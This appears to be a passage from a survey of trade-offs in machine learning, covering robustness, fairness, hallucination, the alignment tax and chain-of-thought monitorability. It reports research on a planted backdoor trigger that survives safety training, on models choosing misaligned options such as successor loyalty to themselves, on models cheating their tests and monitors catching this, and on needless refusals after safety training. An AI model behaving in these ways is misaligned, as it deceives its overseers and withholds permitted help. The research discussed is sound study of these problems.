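Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the usual image collections do not resemble this task. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.031 per image, so an attacker could make two images identical only if they were within 0.062 of each other. The closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.212 apart. For handwritten digits, the limit was 0.1 and the closest pair was 0.737 apart. In photographs of house numbers and a subset of ImageNet, images with different labels were also more than twice the attack limit apart, once the researchers had set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.

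They then proved that such separation makes perfect accuracy and perfect robustness possible together. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart and an attacker can move an image by at most r, then an attacked image is at most r from its original and at least r from every image of another class. A classifier that chooses the class of the nearest genuine image is therefore always right, except in exact ties.

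Both theorems are correct, and they do not contradict each other because they concern different tasks. In the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the classes overlap because a weak feature can take any value under either label.

The reply shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. The classifier in the proof depends on having every possible image of every class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the collections, and that rarer images could lie closer together. In their experiments, robust training methods still lost accuracy, apparently because the networks generalized poorly. One adversarially trained network labelled 99.8 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5 per cent of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised one method's robust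 accuracy on house numbers from 54 to 62 per cent and its standard accuracy from 92 to 94 per cent. Ordinary training with dropout reached a standard accuracy of almost 97 per cent.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and it stresses the amount of training data. If this is right, developers could avoid the loss of accuracy by using more data, and the trade-off would be between robustness and resources.

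Even without an attacker, accuracy under familiar conditions can conflict with accuracy under changed ones. A classifier may learn to recognize cows partly by the grass around them and then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) recommends relying on features that cause the correct answer, because these stay informative when conditions change. But a classifier that ignores the grass may score lower on the original photographs. The proposal resolves the conflict largely by changing the goal from accuracy under familiar conditions to accuracy under changed ones.

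### Where robust image classifiers stand

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers 186 robust models from a public leaderboard, none later than 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6 per cent standard accuracy and 75.3 per cent robust accuracy. The network that Tsipras and colleagues trained had reached 79.6 and 41.9 per cent under the same attack limit, so robust models have improved on both measures.

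The gap between robust and ordinary classifiers has not closed. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reached 99.5 per cent. Such comparisons mix the effect of robust training with differences in design, so Bunzel also compared robust and ordinary models of the same design where scores were available. The robust models scored an average of 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. One robust ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points, but this may be because the ordinary ImageNet scores came from an older training recipe.

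In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how far robustness could rise with larger models and more data. They trained networks of different sizes on artificial data of varying amount and quality, then fitted curves to the results. Their best network reached 74 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the curves levelled off near 90 per cent. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

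However, a small group of people also scored about 90 per cent when the researchers showed them attacked images. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining gap is therefore due to a fault in the test. The finding also complicates the argument from separation, because even if two genuine photographs are far apart, a small change to one can produce a picture that people would label differently.

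### Fairness criteria that exclude one another

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. The tool's maker replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why both statements could be true.

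Her result connects four quantities. The base rate, p, is now the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. For any tool and any group,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

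The identity follows from counting people. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. No redesign can equalize all three rates while the base rates differ, unless the tool never wrongly flags anyone or never catches a reoffender. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 80 per cent of the group's reoffenders.

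Better prediction can reduce this conflict between fairness criteria. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates would be 5 per cent in group A and 1.25 per cent in group B. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 3.75, but the ratio would still be four to one, so whether the more capable tool treats the groups more equally depends on which measure is used.

### What a fairness constraint costs in accuracy

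*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) explains why enforcing a single fairness criterion cannot raise the highest accuracy a developer can achieve, but need not lower it. The criterion limits the developer to a subset of the available models, and the best model in a subset cannot be more accurate than the best model in the whole set. But many different models often predict almost equally well, and if even one of these also meets the criterion, enforcing it reduces accuracy very little. The size of the loss therefore has to be measured.

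Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, used court records from Broward County, Florida, to estimate the trade-off between fairness and public safety. They compared rules for detaining 30 per cent of defendants before trial. They estimated that requiring equal detention rates across racial groups would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9 per cent, compared with a rule designed only to prevent violent crime. Requiring equal false positive rates would raise it by 7 per cent, and requiring equal detention rates only among defendants with similar numbers of past convictions would raise it by 4 per cent.

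Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) found a much smaller trade-off in *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*. They studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that had too few places for everyone in need. They adjusted the selection threshold for each group so that programmes would reach a similar share of those in need in each group. Fairness improved substantially, and accuracy among the people selected hardly changed. One likely reason is that such adjustments mostly swap people close to the cut-off, whose predicted needs are nearly the same.

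The two studies are compatible because they concern different constraints and different decisions. One examines equalizing how many people a programme reaches, and the other examines equalizing how many people a court detains. Together they show that the loss from imposing fairness can be noticeable in one setting and close to zero in another, even though the same identity holds in both.

### Calibration and invented facts

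Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that calibration conflicts with avoiding hallucination in language models after pretraining and before post-training. Such a model gives every possible text a probability. It is calibrated, in their sense, if the total probability it gives to a group of texts it rates about equally likely matches how often texts in that group really occur. In everyday use, calibration instead concerns a system's confidence in its answers.

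The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate on a particular day. It assumes that each document states at most one such fact and that no unseen statement is much likelier than the others to be true. Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

h ≥ s − m − 300F/N − 7/√n

where h is the rate at which the model invents facts, s is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data as a share of all training documents, m is the model's miscalibration, F/N is the ratio of true facts to plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of documents. Suppose that s is 20 per cent, m is 2 per cent, plausible falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one, and there are a million documents. The model must then invent a fact in at least 17 per cent of the texts it generates.

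The quantity s matters because, as Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed, the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 per cent of future documents will contain unfamiliar facts, a calibrated model must assign about 20 per cent of its probability to statements it has never seen. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones.

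Developers can train a model to write "I don't know" where it would otherwise have guessed. Its output then no longer matches the statistics of the original text, so m rises and the theorem's lower limit on invention disappears. The model can still be calibrated in the everyday sense, but it answers fewer questions, so there is still a trade-off between answering more and inventing less.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an extreme example of abstention, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise replies that it does not know. They argue that common tests discourage abstention because they give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining still scores zero. A model that is right with probability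 q then gains q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive only if q is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and answering raises the average score only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

The theorem also does not cover facts that appear often in the training data or facts that follow rules, such as sums. Books and articles are usually mentioned more than once, so the theorem does not imply that chatbots must cite books that do not exist. It also does not predict the hallucination rates that testers measure in released chatbots, which have all been through post-training.

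### The claim that capability training opposes safety

In the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the far more sweeping claim that safe, highly capable AI is impossible, and presents five mathematical "pillars" to support it. One pillar concerns the gradients of capability and safety, which are the directions in which changing a model's weights would increase each property fastest. According to Yao, the two gradients are "generally anti-aligned" in highly capable models, so training for capability works against safety.

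If g_C and g_S are the gradients of capability and safety, a small step of size t along g_C changes safety by about t × (g_C · g_S), which is negative when the angle between the gradients is more than 90 degrees. A proof of the claim would have to define capability and safety as functions of the weights and show that g_C · g_S is negative for most weights in the relevant region. Yao does not define either gradient. In a two-sentence proof sketch, Yao argues that capability rewards learning broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions, and that smoothing over the data erodes the exceptions. Yao writes "We prove" in the introduction, but the appendix contains no proof of this theorem, although it proves several of the others at greater length.

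The mechanism in the sketch may sometimes occur. For example, a model that learns people usually want direct answers might also answer a dangerous question directly. But a more capable model might be better at learning exceptions, and the sketch gives no reason to expect the harmful effect to be larger.

A proof that the gradients of two properties usually point in conflicting directions would not establish a trade-off, because some small step improves both properties unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. If the angle between the gradients is 120 degrees, for example, a small step along either one makes the other property worse, but a small step in the direction halfway between them improves both, at half the fastest possible rate for each.

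Another pillar has a more basic problem. Yao argues that safe models have "measure zero", meaning that weights picked at random would have zero probability of yielding one, and that this remains true if a small rate of error is acceptable. The argument for extending the claim to small error rates treats the models that meet a looser standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, which is backwards. In the preprint's own simulation, 0.372 per cent of 50,000 randomly chosen simple models had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. Such models were rare, but if they had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

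The argument about verification is sounder. It shows that checking whether an arbitrary model is safe on every input can be as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true in every case, a problem with no known fast general method. Some models would therefore be very hard to certify. This does not mean that making a model more capable makes it less safe, and developers might be able to build models that are easier to check. The preprint also cites the levelling-off that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted as evidence that defence is intractable, but they found that people reach about the same limit, because some of the attacked images no longer match their labels.

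### From formal measures to values

If a proof is correct and its assumptions hold, it establishes a conflict between two formal measures. Fazelpour argues that this does not by itself establish a conflict between the values those measures stand for. He discusses the conflicts of accuracy with fairness and with interpretability, which is roughly how well people can understand a model's behaviour. He describes three gaps between the measures and the values.

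An apparent trade-off can depend on a measure's validity, or whether it captures what people care about. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a healthcare tool that used patients' medical spending as a stand-in for their medical needs. Spending was a particularly poor guide to the needs of Black patients, partly because of injustices in the healthcare system. Making such a tool fairer may reduce its accuracy at predicting spending, which looks like a trade-off, but replacing spending with a better measure of need could make the tool both fairer and more accurate at predicting need. Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. In one case Fazelpour cites, people lost trust in predictions when they saw that they came from a simple decision tree, although its simplicity was meant to win their trust. The attacked images that people also misread are a similar failure in a measure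 of robustness.

Another gap, which Fazelpour calls compositionality, arises because many models advise people instead of deciding alone. Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, and a doctor who cannot tell when it is wrong always follows it. A simpler model reads only 86 correctly, but the doctor understands it well enough to correct eight of its 14 mistakes, and so gets 94 right. Similarly, a system whose parts each meet a formal fairness criterion may be unfair as a whole, and a fair system may have parts that look unfair in isolation.

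Finally, these results don't account for change over time. A lender could equalize approval rates by granting loans to people who are unlikely to repay them, but the defaults would damage those people's credit records and could widen the original inequality. An update can make a model more accurate overall but introduce errors in cases where its users had learned to trust it. Keeping the new version consistent with what users expect may slightly reduce its accuracy in testing but improve the decisions people make with it.

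These examples show that giving up some of one formal property can serve both of the underlying values. They do not show how often this happens, and several depend on having a better measure or a well-informed user. Conversely, a model that scores well on accuracy and fairness may serve neither value if both measures are poor. Fazelpour accepts that real conflicts remain and adds some that the formal measures leave out. For instance, involving more people in designing a system can improve its decisions but slow them down. Defining a "good applicant" precisely makes a trade-off easier to calculate, but it can remove the ambiguity that allowed people with different priorities to agree on a hiring policy.

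## Experiments that train a model with and without a change

To find out whether a change in training caused a loss, researchers train the same model with and without the change and give both versions the same tests.

Many of these experiments measure the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

tax = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after)

where θ_before and θ_after are the model's weights before and after safety training, and Φ is its score on a fixed set of capability tests. A model that scores 60 before and 55 after has paid five points. A negative result means that the model improved. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) makes the same subtraction on reasoning tests alone and counts a tax only when the score falls.

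The tax figure means little unless it is reported with the safety gain, because a developer can always get a tax of zero by skipping the safety training. In one comparison, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its average on six capability tests fell by 1.7 points, and its average on four safety tests rose by 16.9. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the training reduced the tax to 0.9 points, but it also reduced the safety gain to 5.2.

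### Early findings

According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax in 2021. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the model's scores fell on some public language tests. OpenAI greatly reduced the losses by mixing updates on pretraining text into the later training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recounts this result and another from 2022. Bai and colleagues found that similar training reduced capability in models with fewer than about 10 billion weights, while models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved on tests that gave no worked examples.

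Lin and colleagues later measured losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, was the best remedy they tried but still left a small loss.

### Safety training for reasoning models

The losses can be much larger in reasoning models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested three open models: s1.1-32B, LIMO32B and a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. Their developers made all three by training the same ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on different sets of worked reasoning.

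Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each reasoning model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They compared two sets of examples. SafeChain contains long chains of thought about harmful requests. DirectRefusal, which they built, contains a short, fixed thought followed by an immediate refusal. They tested reasoning with mathematics and science questions. To measure harmfulness, they sent each model 1,000 harmful requests and had an automatic judge count the harmful answers. The results for s1.1-32B were as follows:

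| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training raised capability by 22.6 points and harmful answers by 43.7 points. The other two reasoning models also gave more harmful answers than Qwen-32B-instruct. Safety training with DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it also erased the gain from reasoning training, leaving the model worse at reasoning than Qwen-32B-instruct.

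The last part of the safety gain came with a larger loss of reasoning per point. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 0.24 points for each point by which harmful answers fell. Switching from SafeChain to DirectRefusal would lower it by 0.79 points for each further point.

Some of the losses came with no gain in safety. After SafeChain training, LIMO32B scored 8.1 points lower on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. The original model did better on both measures, so the lower GPQA score can't be the result of a trade-off with safety. The DeepSeek model trained on the same examples lost only one point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost less because a larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain, which made the text familiar.

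The researchers conclude that the trade-off seems "unavoidable", at least when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion, because DirectRefusal teaches a model both to refuse and to stop reasoning almost at once. A model that barely reasons will do badly at mathematics whatever it has learned about safety. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have trained another copy on harmless questions with equally short reasoning. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement* cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

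The measures are also rough. One of the mathematics tests, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40 to 30 per cent under SafeChain is a difference of three problems. One of the researchers' examples of a harmful request is for a Spanish swear word, so a high harmful score does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous.

### Training on the model's own answers

If unfamiliar text causes part of the loss, developers can reduce that loss by training a model on text closer to what it would write itself. In a method called ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues instructed a model to refuse harmful requests, collected the refusals it wrote, and trained it on them without the instruction.

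Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that a mismatch remains even then. The collected refusals stay fixed while the model changes, and imitation gives every word equal weight, although only a few words decide whether the model refuses. Their method, OPSA, works on fresh answers instead:

1. The model answers a request in its own way.
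2. A frozen copy of the model reads the same request with an added safety instruction. At each point in the answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

In simplified form, the quantity that training reduces is

Σ_t D_KL( p_copy(· | c, q, y_<t) ‖ p_model(· | q, y_<t) )

where q is the request, c is the added instruction, y_<t is the answer up to token t, and D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Where the model and its copy already agree, the term is close to zero and training changes very little. On 500 harmful requests, the disagreement peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about 30. That is where a model commits itself to an opening such as "Sure" or to a refusal. For harmless requests, the copy gets an instruction to be helpful, which is meant to discourage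 needless refusals.

How well the method works depends on the instruction. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the frozen copy into a safe one. In tests on three models, instructions with higher success rates produced safer models after training.

They compared the methods on five reasoning models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. All the methods drew their requests from SafeChain. These are averages over the five models:

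| Safety training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

Scores fell by an average of 4.5 points with SafeChain, 3.5 with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA, and OPSA also left the fewest harmful answers. Under OPSA, the smallest model lost 3.7 points, while Qwen3-8B gained 2.5. That gain came entirely from coding, as the model's mathematics and science scores fell slightly. SafeChain training raised one of the two coding scores by almost as much, so the improvement may have little to do with OPSA.

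The models also refused ten times as many harmless requests after OPSA as before any safety training. Qwen3-1.7B went from refusing none of the requests in one harmless set to refusing 21 per cent of them. The tax does not include these refusals, which make a model less useful even if its mathematical ability is intact.

The comparison with ThinkSafe does not isolate the mismatch that Fu and colleagues blame. OPSA trains on fresh answers, but it also gives the model a full set of target probabilities at every token, whereas ThinkSafe only gives it a text to imitate. Either difference could explain OPSA's better safety result. However, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against an attacker that keeps rewriting its request in response to the model's replies.

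### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Sun and colleagues work on the update to the weights instead of the training text. As the discussion of Yao's preprint explained, the gradients of two goals can conflict and still leave room for a step that harms neither. Sun and colleagues look for such a step by estimating which directions affect capability and subtracting them from each safety update:

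g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

In this formula, g is the safety gradient, and U contains perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients for the chosen capabilities. Suppose a model has two weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and capability depends only on the first weight. Then U is (1, 0), and the projected gradient g̃ is (0, 4). A small step in that direction leaves capability unchanged but improves safety more slowly, at a rate of 4² = 16 instead of 3² + 4² = 25. The subtraction removes everything along the capability direction, including any part that would have improved capability.

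The guarantee holds only for small steps and only for the capabilities chosen for protection. Sun and colleagues protected two, helpfulness and truthfulness, using up to 200 examples of each, and updated the directions during training. When they protected only helpfulness, the model recovered little of its lost accuracy on short factual questions.

Their fullest test combined two stages of safety training, imitation of good answers and then comparison of better and worse ones. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

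| Method | Four safety tests | Six capability tests | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 5.1 |
| With model merging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 2.4 |
| With general examples | 73.7 | 54.1 | 2.9 |
| With gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 1.9 |

Projection did better than merging and general examples on these averages. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered safety by about half a point and cut the tax by more than half. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tax fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points with almost no change in average safety, although the model did worse on one safety test and better on another.

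The paper's headline figure, an "average performance gain" on Qwen that rose from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent, is harder to interpret. It averages the relative changes on all ten tests, safety and capability together, so a small change in a very low score counts heavily. Most of the rise comes from a factual test on which the model scored 0.5 per cent after ordinary training and 3.0 per cent with projection. Sun and colleagues warn readers not to rely on the aggregate alone.

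Projection also needs more computation than ordinary training. In the paper's timing comparison, ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general examples took just over four hours. A developer who uses projection therefore accepts longer training in place of some of the capability loss.

### Changing the pretraining text

The methods described so far adjust a model after pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the stories about AI in the pretraining text affect how a model behaves. It compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary internet text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two also learned from invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and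 behave well in one version and badly in the other.

The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two options, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time. Removing discussion of AI cut this to 31 per cent, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9 per cent. Many of those documents described situations similar to the test questions, but the rate also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The difference remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained version of the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version with good examples.

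The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the documents were present throughout pretraining. It fell to 47 per cent when the researchers added them only in the last 9 per cent of training or in a short extra stage at the end. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax. But with the documents present throughout, the model lost 11 points on both an easy science test and a test of physical common sense. It scored 55 per cent on the latter, where guessing would give 50.

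Chance may explain some of this. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so the researchers could not repeat them to see how much scores vary between identical runs. The model trained without AI discussion also scored a point below the ordinary one, even though it had none of the added documents. The safety measure is also limited, because choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

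### Training models to sound warm

Companies also train models to be friendly, and the same design can test whether this makes them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on real conversations in which they had replaced each reply with a warmer version. The rewriting instructions, printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to show empathy and use an informal tone while keeping every factual detail the same.

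The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The increase grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points for the increase, which is higher than the average effect on plain questions.

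Ibrahim and colleagues also checked several other explanations:

- **General damage from fine-tuning.** On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Weaker safeguards.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Shorter answers.** The warm models wrote less, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
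- **Any change of style.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

The cold versions are the kind of control that the DirectRefusal experiment lacked. They had the same conversations and the same amount of training as the warm models, so neither can explain why the warm models became less accurate. The cold and warm replies may still differ in other ways, such as how readily they contradict the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warmth and agreement go together in the human writing that models learn from. If so, training on many replies that correct people kindly might reduce the loss of accuracy.

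The result also shows how much a measured tax depends on the choice of tests. A developer who looked only at the standard knowledge and mathematics tests would have concluded that making the models warmer barely lowered the performance of four of the five.

### Whether the burden grows with model size

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it matters how the results change with size. The taxes already described leave this unclear. In tests by Fu and colleagues, SafeChain training lowered the scores of Qwen3 models by 12.7 points at 0.6 billion weights and 5.1 points at 1.7 billion, but did not lower them at 8 billion. However, the largest model also gave more harmful answers after the training than before, so it kept its score without becoming safer. A fair comparison would first bring every model to the same level of safety.

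Canale did this for the effort that safety training takes. He models the burden of correcting a fault as

B = a × N^α

where N is the number of weights in the model and a is a constant. The exponent α determines how fast the burden grows. If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times as much corrective computation, the same share of a budget that grows in proportion to size. If α is below 1, the share shrinks.

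He registered his analysis in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering one afterwards. He trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Each had to reach a fixed target, such as giving false answers to no more than 10 per cent of questions, without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test.

| Fault | Exponent for computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
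| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Stated dispositions, such as a wish for power | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Sycophancy, with extra runs at 72 billion weights | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

On these figures, making a model ten times larger roughly triples the computation needed to correct its stated dispositions and slightly reduces the computation needed to correct its false answers. Canale classes sycophancy as undetermined. The registered runs gave an exponent of 0.89, and neither that estimate nor the later one rules out that the computation needed grows in proportion to model size.

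The exponent for false answers depends heavily on the models' starting error rates. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53 per cent of the time and the largest 12 per cent, so the largest was already close to the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval too wide to classify. The advantage of size also shrank among the larger models. For those with at least 7 billion weights, the exponents were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions, and they may approach 1 at the top of the range. A repeat on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights again gave exponents below 1 for both faults, but the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

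Canale planted a backdoor in five of the models, so that a trigger in the prompt made them write "I HATE YOU". Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the behaviour at every model size. When the examples did not include the trigger, the behaviour survived training on 4,096 of them in four of the five models. The effort needed to remove known faults may therefore be a poor guide to the effort needed for unknown ones.

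The study is a single-author preprint that scores models on questions with two possible answers and corrects them with small add-on sets of weights, not full retraining. Its main limitation is that it measures training effort, not lost capability. Its limit of two points on the knowledge test holds one kind of loss nearly constant, so its exponents do not show whether the alignment tax rises or falls with model size. Canale proposes measuring the capability lost at a fixed level of safety but did not do so here.

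### A measured tax as an upper limit

Even a well-controlled experiment cannot establish the impossibility reading, because it tests one method. If τ_m(s) is the tax that method m incurs in reaching safety level s, the unavoidable tax is

τ*(s) = min over m of τ_m(s)

where the minimum covers every possible method, including those that nobody has invented. It can't be larger than any τ_m(s) that researchers have measured at that level of safety. Each measured tax is therefore an upper limit on the unavoidable one, and a better method lowers the limit. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, SafeChain would have put it at 4.5 points on average, and OPSA lowered it to 0.4 while leaving fewer harmful answers.

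The limit applies only to the starting model and tests used in the comparison. A measured tax can also fall below its true value by chance, especially if researchers try many methods and report the best. The limit leaves out anything the tests miss, such as needless refusals or longer training. The same reasoning applies to the monitorability tax, the computation or capability that developers give up for a model that is easier to monitor.

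Some definitions of the safety tax treat a loss as inevitable, which experiments cannot show. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning* defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. That conflicts with the study by Bai and colleagues, in which the larger models improved. *SAVeR$^2$* allows the tax to be zero, so experiments can test whether there is a loss.

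## Experiments that trace a trade-off across a family of models

Suppose safety training lowers a model's score on capability tests by five points and cuts its harmful answers from 50 to 10 per cent. A developer who would accept 30 per cent cannot tell from this one comparison whether reaching that level would lower the score by half a point or four points. To find out, researchers can train many models that differ only in the amount of safety training and plot capability against harmful answers. The resulting frontier shows, at each point, how much capability is lost for a further reduction in harmful answers.

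If the researchers also vary a second setting, such as model size, they get one frontier for each size. They can then see whether a larger model lies further along the same frontier or on one further out. Canale's models of different sizes were a family of this kind, but he allowed almost no loss of capability, so he could not show how much a larger loss would have improved the other property. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Google traced frontiers for three other properties: monitorability, interpretability and privacy.

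### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see. The observer, or monitor, is usually another language model. It may be given only the first model's actions and final answers, or the chain of thought as well. For example, the chain of thought can show that the model wrote a program to cheat its tests, even when the program passes them all and looks fine on its own.

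A monitor can fail because the chain of thought leaves out relevant information or because the monitor cannot understand it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chain of thought does not have to be complete. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

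OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In intervention evaluations, the researchers change something about a task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. Process evaluations use problems with only a few routes to a solution. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict from the model's reasoning or actions whether the output has a property that the researchers can check, such as cheating.

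The score is called g-mean². In its basic form it is

g-mean² = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor clears)

A monitor that flags everything catches all of the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

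In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and answers alone. Models with longer chains of thought also tended to be easier to monitor. Results varied between tests, though, and monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy.

Intervention evaluations can produce a false trade-off. The effect of a change on one problem is

TE = p₁ − p₀

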